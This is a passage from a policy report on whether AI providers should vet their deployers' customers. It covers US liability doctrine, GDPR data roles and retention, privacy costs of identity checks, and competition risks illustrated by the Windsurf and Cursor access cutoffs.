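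A later Supreme Court case involved a supply chain more like that of AI models, with gunmakers selling to distributors, which sold to dealers. Mexico sued the American gunmakers, alleging that they knew some dealers were selling to traffickers who armed drug cartels. In June 2025, the court unanimously rejected the claim. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gunmakers had assisted, and the court treated their failure to impose stricter controls on dealers as inaction. A provider that fails to check a gateway's customers could make the same argument. Its argument would be weaker if it knew which customer was breaking the law and told the gateway to keep serving it.

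### Where knowledge still counts

**Aiding and abetting under state law.** Many state courts hold a person liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. Unlike *Cox*, this rule does not require proof of encouragement or of a service built for wrongdoing. Courts have still been reluctant to hold banks liable for customers' frauds merely for processing routine payments. In *Garcia*, the judge let the aiding-and-abetting claim against Google proceed because the allegations went beyond routine service.

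A victim who sues a company for negligence doesn't have to show that it wanted to help a wrongdoer. American courts don't generally require a company to protect strangers from its customers, but a specific warning can change what counts as reasonable. Under a rule called negligent entrustment, someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend may be liable if the friend crashes. The rule, as usually stated, also covers people who supply a dangerous thing through someone else. But it was written for physical objects, so a court might not apply it to API access. Many states also restrict negligence claims by victims who lost only money.

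**Sanctions.** Not knowing who the customer was may reduce a provider's civil penalty, but it isn't a complete defence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that gives others the means to deceive the public. The FTC brought such a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce product reviews. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. To settle the case, Rytr accepted an order in December 2024 that banned it from offering any service for writing reviews.

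The FTC cancelled the order a year later, after President Trump's AI Action Plan told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* reported the decision on 22 December 2025. Two commissioners who voted against the original case in 2024 had compared Rytr's tool to pencils and printers, which people can also use to write false advertisements. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, had since become the agency's chairman.

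The reversal did not abandon the legal theory. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which it may still apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use the product to break the law against unfair or deceptive practices.

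The FTC concluded that the complaint fitted none of these situations. The complaint showed that some users generated a great many reviews, but not that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using them to deceive people. It didn't allege that anyone had published the reviews. A provider whose staff had read thousands of letters from one account promising guaranteed returns would find it harder to deny knowing about the deception. Leaving the letters unread might not protect the provider either, because the third situation includes having reason to know.

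### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. For example, a forum is not normally liable for a user's defamatory message, even if a language model wrote it. The protection doesn't cover material that the platform created or helped to develop, and it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims.

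AI companies could argue that a model merely responds to a prompt with information it learned from other people's writing. Opponents could argue that the model composes a new answer, so the company at least helped to develop it. The opponents' argument seems stronger when the harmful words appear nowhere in the prompt or the training data. The company has a better claim to protection if a user pastes in a defamatory paragraph and asks only for a spelling check.

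No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a model's own answers, so a provider cannot count on its protection. During arguments in a companion case to *Taamneh* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text generated by AI, but the Supreme Court decided neither case on that ground. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a radio host's suit over false statements by ChatGPT, but it relied on defamation law. The main defence in *Garcia* was free speech.

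### The incentive not to look

A provider that asks a deployer what it is building, scans the deployer's prompts and records any concerns may be creating evidence that could later be used against the provider. One argument is that, if knowledge leads to liability, providers are better off not checking their customers.

Some case law supports this. In the early 1990s, the online service CompuServe won a defamation case partly because it had not reviewed the material it carried. A few years later, a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that penalty for moderating.

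Similar reasoning helped the property website Zillow in a copyright case that the Ninth Circuit cites. Zillow escaped one claim because it had no means of identifying the infringing photographs that users had uploaded. In *Taamneh*, the justices mentioned the platforms' lack of screening as a sign that they were passive. The family had also accused Google of reviewing and approving ISIS videos for a share of advertising revenue. That claim failed because the family did not specify in the complaint how many videos or how much money was involved, and Thomas noted that the sum might have been only $50. A better-documented claim of this kind could be more serious for an AI provider that had vetted and approved a harmful deployer.

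After *Cox*, the argument is much weaker in copyright. Since knowledge alone no longer creates contributory liability, a provider can look for infringement with less fear that finding it will make the provider liable, but it also has less legal reason to act on what it finds. According to Goodwin, Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule "consigns" the copyright safe harbour to obsolescence, because internet companies no longer need it. Bloomberg Law's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) reports that lawyers think the ruling makes these cases harder to win but does not give companies immunity.

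Outside copyright, a provider that avoids looking still takes a risk, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant both to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. An AI provider that switched off a classifier because it kept flagging a profitable customer would be in a similar position. A provider that had never built the classifier probably would not be, because failing to investigate is not the same as deliberately avoiding the answer.

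Negligence law does more to discourage that second kind of ignorance. A court can ask what a reasonable provider would have foreseen, even if this one knew nothing about the customer. If other providers routinely scan for requests about making weapons, a company that doesn't may struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The victim would still have to show that the provider owed a duty and that scanning would have prevented the harm.

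### What safe harbours protect

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The American copyright safe harbour, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, requires online services to adopt and reasonably apply a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Services that store users' material must also remove infringing items after a valid complaint. Cox could not use the safe harbour because its policy had been inadequate, but Thomas held that losing this defence did not make Cox liable.

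The copyright safe harbour protects companies that respond to complaints and does not require them to search for infringement. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most companies to keep following the safe harbour's rules for extra protection. The safe harbour fits AI providers awkwardly because Congress wrote it for companies that transmit or store other people's material, not for companies whose systems generate material.

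Federal law protects banks differently, shielding them from lawsuits by customers they have reported to the authorities as suspicious. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, banks that have registered with the Treasury can also share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. These rules protect a bank for disclosing a customer's information, but not for helping the customer launder money. Similar rules would help an AI provider that warned a gateway or a competitor about a dangerous customer, but to feel safe investigating in the first place, the provider would need something closer to the copyright model.

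American online services must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but the law does not require them to search for it, and it limits their liability for reporting. Many large companies search anyway and send millions of reports, even though finding the material creates a duty to report it. Public revulsion and the wish to keep criminals off their services may matter more to them than the legal risk. The incentive to avoid searching could be stronger for less notorious kinds of misuse.

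European law has also moved towards protecting companies that look for misuse. In 2020, Javadi and colleagues worried that AI services might lose the legal protection for passive hosts if they monitored customers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, an online intermediary does not lose its protection solely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. It is doubtful whether a company that supplies a model counts as an intermediary under that law.

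### Three providers with the same customer

In January, a company opens an account with an AI provider and builds a chatbot that poses as a doctor and sells counterfeit heart pills. The pills make five people ill every month. The company instructs the model to claim to have a medical licence and to discourage customers from seeing their own doctors, so a reviewer who read the instructions could recognise the scheme. The police shut the company down at the end of December.

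The first provider never checks. The second reads the instructions at the end of March, asks the company for an explanation, gets none and closes the account immediately. The third reads them the same day, and an employee writes a memo calling the chatbot a fraud, but a manager keeps the account open because it brings in $40,000 a month.

| | Never checks | Checks and acts | Checks and does nothing |
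|---|---|---|---|
| People made ill while it serves the company | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| People made ill after it knows | None | None | 45 |
| Aiding and abetting | Weak claim, because it lacks knowledge | Very weak claim | Serious claim |
| Negligence | Depends on whether a reasonable provider would have checked | Weak claim, unless it should have checked sooner | Strong evidence of carelessness, if it owed a duty |
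| FTC's theory | Depends on whether it had reason to know | Weak case | Strong case |

The third provider is in the worst position, but the victims might still lose. The provider could cite *Taamneh* and argue that it had supplied an ordinary service on ordinary terms. The victims would answer that it knew about one particular fraud and that its model was talking to the customers being defrauded. If the provider had also given the company a discount or helped it rewrite the instructions, it would have a much weaker claim to have been passive.

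Ignorance is safer for the first provider than the third provider's knowledge, which is the true part of the incentive argument. But a provider deciding whether to check can also decide what it will do with the results. If it is willing to close harmful accounts, it can expect to end up like the second provider, with 45 fewer injured people who might sue it. (The pill seller might move to another provider and keep making people ill, but without the second provider's help.)

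The choice is harder for a provider that can check more accounts than it can act on. If its software flags 10,000 accounts a month and its staff can review only 500, the other 9,500 stay in its records. A victim's lawyer could present one of those flags as a warning the provider ignored, even if most were false alarms. The provider could defend itself better if it had ranked the flags by the severity of the possible harm, reviewed the worst first and recorded why the rest had to wait. It might also decide to run less software, which current American law does little to prevent.

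## What does tracing downstream users cost in privacy?

A provider that scans its customers' traffic for misuse often handles personal data, even if it never asks for a name. If it also collects names, it takes on legal duties to people it has no contract with and builds files that thieves and governments may want. How much privacy users lose depends mainly on whether the provider identifies every user or only the few whose activity looks dangerous, and on who keeps the records.

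### Who is responsible for a patient's data?

Suppose a clinic in Hamburg offers its patients an app that answers questions about their medicines. The clinic built the app on Claude and has its own account with Anthropic. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic is the controller because it decided to answer patients' questions this way. Anthropic is its processor as long as it uses the question only to produce the answer. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* assigns the same roles for personal data in business customers' prompts.

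Now suppose Anthropic tells the clinic to send every patient's name and date of birth to compare with a list of banned users. The clinic doesn't need this comparison to run its app. Anthropic chose the purpose and the data, so it would probably become a controller for the check while remaining a processor for the conversation. It would need its own legal ground for holding the names, and would normally have to tell patients about the check and answer any who asked to see their records. Anthropic already accepts this role when it checks the identity of its own users; *Identity verification* names the company as data controller for the documents and selfies they submit.

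The companies can't settle their roles by contract alone. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, looks at who has "genuine, real-life influence and control" over the processing, as it explains in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) that "provider" and "deployer" in the AI Act don't correspond to controller and processor, and recommends assessing each case separately. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, also treats roles as dependent on the facts in its July 2026 draft on web scraping, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the board promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the AI Act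 and data protection law interact.

None of the published guidance above covers providers checking their customers' customers. The hardest case is a provider that scans conversations for misuse without collecting names. Javadi and colleagues thought such a provider would probably be a controller for the scanning. The provider could argue that it scans on the clinic's behalf. That argument is more convincing if the clinic asked for the scan and receives the results than if the provider uses them to ban the clinic.

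Health data make this harder, because the GDPR forbids using them unless a specific exception applies. Even a bare list of names from the clinic's app would show who its patients are. Javadi and colleagues point out that a law that required monitoring and included safeguards could provide an exception.

### How much to collect and how long to keep it

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a controller may collect only the personal data that its purpose requires. The EDPB stresses in its web-scraping draft that this still allows developers to train models on large volumes of data, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape*. But the provider has to justify each item it collects. Anthropic can block a patient who misuses the app with just a code for that patient. It would need a name only for something a code can't do, such as recognising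 the same person at another clinic.

Purpose limitation restricts how the provider can use personal data after collecting it. If Anthropic collected patients' names to enforce bans, it could not simply reuse them for advertising. The provider must also delete personal data once it no longer needs it, which makes a permanent ban hard to enforce. It could keep a short record of the banned person and delete everyone else's documents.

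Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety classifier scores for up to seven. Its help page on identity checks gave no retention period for the identity documents, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Persona, the outside company that collects the documents, deletes them within limits that Anthropic sets.

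### Contracts under which the provider stores no prompts

Many hospitals, banks and law firms don't want a provider to keep their data. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. This protects patients and clients if someone breaks into the provider's systems, but it removes most of the evidence an investigator would want.

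Suppose a man uses the clinic's app in January to work out a lethal dose for his wife, and the police arrest him in March. Under a ZDR agreement, the provider would normally have deleted the text as soon as it answered. Even under ordinary retention, the text might be gone by March, because OpenAI's *Your data* gives 30 days as the usual limit for its abuse-monitoring logs. The police would then have to rely on the clinic having kept a copy.

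Providers make exceptions for suspected abuse:

- Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even under a ZDR agreement. If its systems flag a conversation, it may also keep the text for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.
- The 30-day storage rule for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models takes precedence over ZDR, unless Anthropic authorises an exception or the customer uses its newer system for customer-held records.
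- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them.
- OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for certain models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store flagged content and have people read it.

These exceptions depend on someone noticing a problem early. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before it withdraws ZDR, so the earlier conversations will already be gone. A classifier can only save a conversation that it flags as suspicious at the time. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each attempt may reveal little without the others, which are not kept under a ZDR agreement.

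Both companies now offer a compromise in which software compares conversations over time but the provider's staff can't read them. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends its warnings to the customer, who has to staff the alert queue (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). A clinic that chose it would have to find someone to deal with the warnings.

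OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends OpenAI the type and severity of any suspected misuse (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). This lets OpenAI act against a dishonest customer that would ignore a warning about itself. But OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check whether the software was wrong. An honest clinic that wants to contest a suspension may have to show OpenAI the patient's words, which the system was meant to keep private.

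### Four ways to identify a user

A provider can learn who is behind a request in four main ways. The table applies each one to the Hamburg clinic. In the last one, the clinic is the intermediary between its patients and the provider.

| Design | What the provider learns | What a breach at the provider or its contractor would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents for every patient | Name, date of birth, document number and often a photograph | Enough for identity theft, and the fact that each person uses the clinic |
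| Business identity only | The clinic's name, address and perhaps its owners | Mostly public information about the clinic |
| A pseudonymous identifier | Which requests came from the same patient | Each patient's pattern of use, and names if thieves can reverse the codes |
| The clinic holds identities and releases one on a justified request | Usually no names, and one patient's details after a request | The few names the clinic has released |

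Anthropic already has the technical means for most of these. A platform can create a profile for each of its customers and attach it to their requests. According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, the profile can describe an individual user of the platform's product or a company to which the platform resells Claude. It can include a name, a country, a sign-up date and hashes of the name and email address, all optional. Anthropic does not verify what the platform reports about these customers, according to its *User Profiles*. For a stronger check, the platform can create a link that sends a customer to Anthropic's Verification Portal.

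Business identity costs patients the least privacy, but it would not help the provider find one harmful patient at an honest clinic. (A reseller may also regard its list of business customers as a trade secret.)

The fourth design suits that case because the clinic already knows its patients. The provider sends the clinic a code and the reason for its concern, and the clinic can often close the patient's account itself, so the provider doesn't need the name. Thieves who broke into the clinic could still take its patient list, but that risk existed before the clinic used any AI.

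A provider can sometimes check users without receiving their documents. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes an age check by the company Yoti, which deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the person's age. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. This works well for enforcing a minimum age, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a ban, because a banned user can come back and pass again if nobody keeps a record to compare against.

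### Why a hashed email address is not anonymous

Providers suggest hashed email addresses as user codes. The hashes are hard to reverse, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. An ordinary graphics card can hash a billion addresses in seconds. A provider with hundreds of millions of consumer accounts already has such a list, and a thief could use addresses from old data leaks.

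The EDPB's draft guideline on anonymisation, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026, sets three tests. As Europrivacy summarises them, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link records about the same person, or infer something about that person. Data that fail any test need further analysis. The hash is meant to isolate one user and link that user's requests, so it fails the first two tests. If the linked requests are about HIV medicines, it probably fails the third as well.

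The GDPR treats data as pseudonymised if someone needs extra information to connect them to a person. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held that such data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has a reasonable way to identify the person. A provider that holds the person's email address in another database would struggle to argue that it can't reasonably identify them.

The clinic can make the code safer by adding a secret key before hashing. The provider then can't test its own list of addresses against the code, although the clinic can still identify the patient. But the provider also can't recognise the same banned person at another clinic that uses a different key. The code also doesn't hide the patient's identity if she types her name into the chat.

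### What happened at Discord

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had compromised a contractor that handled its customer service. The intruder may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to review appeals of Discord's decisions about users' ages.

The documents were vulnerable because people needed access to them, and Anthropic's checks create a similar need. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the documents and selfies and Anthropic doesn't copy them, but Anthropic staff can open the records through Persona's platform when they review an appeal. This doesn't mean Persona's security is poor, but leaving documents with a contractor moves the risk without removing it.

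Discord had more than 200 million monthly users, so the breach affected fewer than one in 2,000 of them. If Discord had collected documents from everyone and stored them in the same place, the same intrusion could have exposed thousands of times as many people. A stolen passport photograph also does lasting damage, because its owner can't change their face or date of birth as they would a password.

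### People with good reasons to stay unidentified

People may avoid identity checks for legitimate reasons. A journalist may use a research app to go through leaked documents about a government minister, a dissident may translate a pamphlet, or a patient may ask about an abortion in a place that punishes it. If a provider or its contractor holds their names, a government with power over that company can demand them, as the US government can with Persona. A valid court order would override a provider's promise to use the records only against misuse, but the provider could not hand over a name it never had.

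Some people would stop asking questions if they knew that a company was recording who they were. This harm would not appear in a breach report, but it would be serious in a medical app, because the patients most embarrassed by a question may be the ones who most need an answer.

Identity checks also exclude people who lack accepted documents. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that a particular system won't accept. Anthropic refuses photocopies, mobile driving licences and temporary paper documents, so someone waiting for a replacement passport might fail. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's checks apply only to certain consumer uses, which limits the harm for now. If every app built on Claude required them, people without accepted documents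 would also lose access to the Hamburg clinic's app and the student's tutoring app.

### Asking about a few users instead of all of them

These objections are strongest against universal identity checks. A provider can instead do what correspondent banks do and ask about a particular customer only after monitoring raises a concern. Suppose the clinic's app has 10,000 patients. In a year, the provider's software flags 20 of their codes, the clinic explains 17 of the flags, and the provider asks for the names of the other three patients. A universal check would have collected identity documents from all 10,000.

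The other 9,997 users still give up some privacy, because software has to analyse their conversations to find the suspicious ones. For a patient, the conversation may be more sensitive than her name. Scanning every conversation while identifying few users is therefore not obviously less intrusive than identifying every user without scanning. But identifying every user would not replace monitoring, because identity documents don't show how someone will use the model. To catch misuse by people with valid documents, a provider would have to scan their conversations as well.

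Targeted requests fail if the intermediary lies or doesn't know who its users are. A free app that requires no account may have nothing to hand over except an IP address. The provider could respond by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to identified users, while leaving ordinary questions, such as a patient's question about ibuprofen, open to everyone. A security researcher who wants help attacking a network would then have to show an identity document.

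## Could providers use customer information to compete unfairly?

AI providers often sell to companies they compete with. Anthropic supplies Claude to the makers of coding tools and launched its own, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to The American Bazaar. If a provider in this position asks a deployer who its customers are, the answer may help it catch misuse, but the provider also learns which markets are worth entering and whom to approach. No published evidence shows a provider using a deployer's customer data this way. Providers have cut off deployers that a rival was buying, but that is a different problem and needs different remedies.

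### How much a customer list would add

Suppose the Ohio company has spent years finding the 400 clinics that buy its medicines chatbot. Its provider asks for each clinic's name, size and monthly use as part of a safety check. If the provider later launched its own medicines chatbot, its sales staff could call the 50 heaviest users and offer them a lower price.

The provider would already know some of this information from its billing records and the deployer's instructions to the model. FTC staff warned in January 2024 that companies selling model access could infer a customer's size and growth from its API use.

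Deployers also volunteer such figures. According to a case study published by Anthropic, Windsurf, a coding tool built partly on Claude, had 10,000 users within two days of launch and hundreds of thousands by the end of the second week. Windsurf took part in the case study, so publishing the figures was marketing, not misuse. From a full KYCC check, a provider would also learn which customers to contact, which it can't learn from traffic and growth figures.

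### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025, after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three Claude models with less than a week's notice.

Windsurf's account appears in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, later bought Windsurf. Windsurf said that it had always been willing to pay and that other suppliers of Claude could not meet the demand at short notice. It removed Claude from free and trial accounts, offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount instead, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry.

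Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply its models to a rival, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that Windsurf was still an independent company as far as the public knew.

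The evidence fits Kaplan's explanation better than an attempt to weaken a competitor, although Anthropic had a motive for that too, because Windsurf competed with Claude Code. Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot also compete with Claude Code, yet The American Bazaar reports that all three seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 on the day it launched. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Cognition agreed to buy the company, and within days, by 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may also have had more computing power by then.

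After the cut-off, Windsurf's free users could still reach Claude if they supplied a key from their own Anthropic account. Those who did became Anthropic's direct customers, and Anthropic learned who they were. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned this or used the information to sell Claude Code, and Windsurf's statement did not accuse it of exploiting data.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A similar dispute broke out in 2026 over Cursor, which competes with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In August, SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and that Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra. It proposed 12 November as the cutoff date for existing models.

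OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to a lack of confidence that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI praised Cursor and did not accuse it of any wrongdoing.

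Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, argues that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI business. According to Slashdot, Cursor had also built its own model, Composer 2, on the Chinese model Kimi.

An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI was enforcing its terms or weakening a competitor, and it may have been doing both. Customer checks could make such cases harder to judge, because a provider that knows more about a deployer's owners and customers has more possible grounds for dropping it, some of them legitimate. But in both disputes the provider acted on a change of ownership that was in the news, so even a strict ban on misusing customer lists would not have protected Windsurf or Cursor.

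### Competition authorities on shared data

The closest official study, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers cloud companies rather than model providers. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. All three cloud companies sell outside developers' models alongside their own, so they can see which models customers choose and how heavily customers use them. They could use that information to design competing products.

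FTC staff found that at least one of the companies tracks how often customers use its own models compared with outside ones, and uses the results in business decisions that the report doesn't specify. Such data can cover every developer on a platform, not only the partners. Microsoft's catalogue alone held nearly 1,700 models in May 2024. In an internal document, one of the companies studied described a risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

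The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how much this meant. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC press release that such partnerships could "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts but called the section on possible effects speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He became chairman later that month. Three partnerships are a thin basis for predictions about a whole industry, but the section he criticised also contains the finding about business decisions, which came from documents the companies had provided.

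Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships and, between September 2024 and March 2025, concluded that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. Those decisions were about jurisdiction, so they do not settle how the partners may use customer data.

The most specific rule is Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars a "gatekeeper" from competing with its business users by using non-public data that those users, or their customers, generate or provide on its platform. A list of the Ohio company's clinics would fit that description well. But the ban applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only to the services named in the designation. The Act's list of eligible services includes cloud computing but has no separate entry for selling access to a model. In November 2025 the Commission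 opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

The rule has a precedent in a case about Amazon's marketplace. The Commission suspected Amazon of using private data about independent sellers to guide its own retail business. Amazon promised not to do so, and in December 2022 the Commission made the promise binding without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law.

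American deployers depend more on their contracts and on trade secret law. A customer list can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a deployer should get a promise of confidentiality before handing one over. Neither protection helps a deployer whose provider stops selling to it. American antitrust law generally leaves companies free to choose their customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. Europe's rules on switching between cloud services don't help a dropped deployer either because, as Constantin notes, they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

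### The cost to small deployers

KYCC could distort competition even if every provider kept the data confidential. Suppose a deployer has to spend $30,000 a year on software and staff time to check its customers and answer the provider's questions. That is 0.15% of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue, and 20% for a start-up with $150,000. The provider would avoid most of this expense for its own product, because the product's users already have accounts with the provider. The checks would therefore raise its competitors' costs by more than its own.

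If reviewing a small deployer costs the provider $500 and the deployer brings in $300 of profit a year, the provider's cheapest response is to refuse the customer, much as correspondent banks dropped small respondent banks. A cautious provider might also turn away all deployers that make products for children, or all those in a particular country, including the careful ones.

Nobody appears to have measured this effect among AI deployers, and the comparison with banks may exaggerate it. Providers already accept most customers automatically, so a light check could cost them a few dollars. The danger is greater if the law holds a provider liable for whatever its reviewers miss.

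### Leaving for a model nobody supervises

A deployer that finds the checks too costly or intrusive can download a model and run it without a provider. Many American companies already do. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into the use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. They found that use was widespread and often hard to track, and attributed it to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names the three companies they examined as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

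Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and one assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore has no Airbnb account to check or close. That would appeal to any deployer that had seen what happened to Windsurf.

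Price seems to explain most of this movement. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". It also repeats a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The House investigation's main reasons do not include customer checks. But Slashdot reports that an aide to the committees described companies having to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones, so limits on access may play some part.

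KYCC would give companies another reason to leave their provider when many are already thinking of doing so. Losing Airbnb would be less worrying, because it has a reputation to protect and staff to test what it builds. But a careless company might download a model just to avoid questions about its medicines chatbot. If the checks drive away many careless companies, providers will know less about risky products than before.

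### Walls, registries and notice

A provider could keep the results of its customer checks in a database that only safety staff can open. It could forbid those staff to share the contents with sales or product teams, record every access, and let an outside auditor inspect the records. If the provider then launched a medicines chatbot and approached the Ohio company's clinics, the auditor could check whether anyone had first opened its list of those clinics.

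Such a wall has gaps, because the same executives oversee both sides and the sales side needs the billing data. It would hide the names of the 400 clinics but not that the Ohio company's bill had tripled. The contract should therefore forbid the provider from using a deployer's data to compete with that deployer, whichever department holds the data. Even then, the Ohio company would struggle to prove a breach, since the provider could say it had read about medicines chatbots in a newspaper. Collecting less data is more reliable, because a provider that asks only for one clinic's name after a warning gives its sales staff little to exploit.

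A shared registry would protect companies' information and reduce the cost of checks. An independent body would verify a company once and tell each provider only that it had passed. If a start-up buys from four providers and each check costs it $2,000, a registry would cut the bill from $8,000 to $2,000. SWIFT, the payment-message network, runs a similar registry, where banks file their documents once and decide which other banks may see them. It covers banks but not their customers, and an AI registry could likewise cover only businesses.

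A mistake in the registry could shut a company out of every provider at once. If the largest providers ran the registry, they could also use it to exclude a competitor together, which would do more harm than any of them could do alone. The registry's managers would need to be independent of the providers, and companies would need a quick way to correct errors.

Advance notice would have helped Windsurf most. The company said other suppliers had some Claude capacity, but not enough on such short notice. Cursor had 76 days between OpenAI's announcement and the proposed shutoff, long enough to move its users to other models. A fixed minimum notice period would need an exception for dangerous customers, because a company selling counterfeit heart pills should not keep its access for another 11 weeks. The provider could suspend such an account at once and hear the appeal afterwards.

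Appeals work best against factual mistakes, such as when a classifier mislabels a poison-control service as a poisoner. They would do little against a decision like Anthropic's, where both sides agreed on the facts. A deployer in that position needs a notice period in its contract and a second supplier. Requiring providers to state whether they are ending a contract for safety or business reasons would also help, by making it harder to pass off the removal of a competitor as a failed customer check.

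## What would a workable check on customers' customers look like?

A workable check would borrow the main duties of correspondent banks. A provider would vet each intermediary, learn in general terms whom it serves, and ask about an individual customer only when something looked wrong. The provider would require verified names only for the few capabilities that could do the most damage. No AI proposal appears to use the name KYCC, but several include parts of this scheme, and American guidance for sellers of synthetic DNA comes close to it.

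### Proposals for checking AI customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government regulate companies that rent out computing power. These companies would verify any customer using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4. They would record the customer's directors, owners and general purpose, watch for changes in use, and report high-risk customers to the government. Where relevant, they would investigate any subletting of the computing power, which is the closest the scheme comes to checking customers' customers.

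Egan and Heim kept the scheme narrow to limit its cost. They cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of developers would have faced the checks. The maker of a medicines chatbot would have been far below the threshold, and Egan and Heim left the use of finished models to later work.

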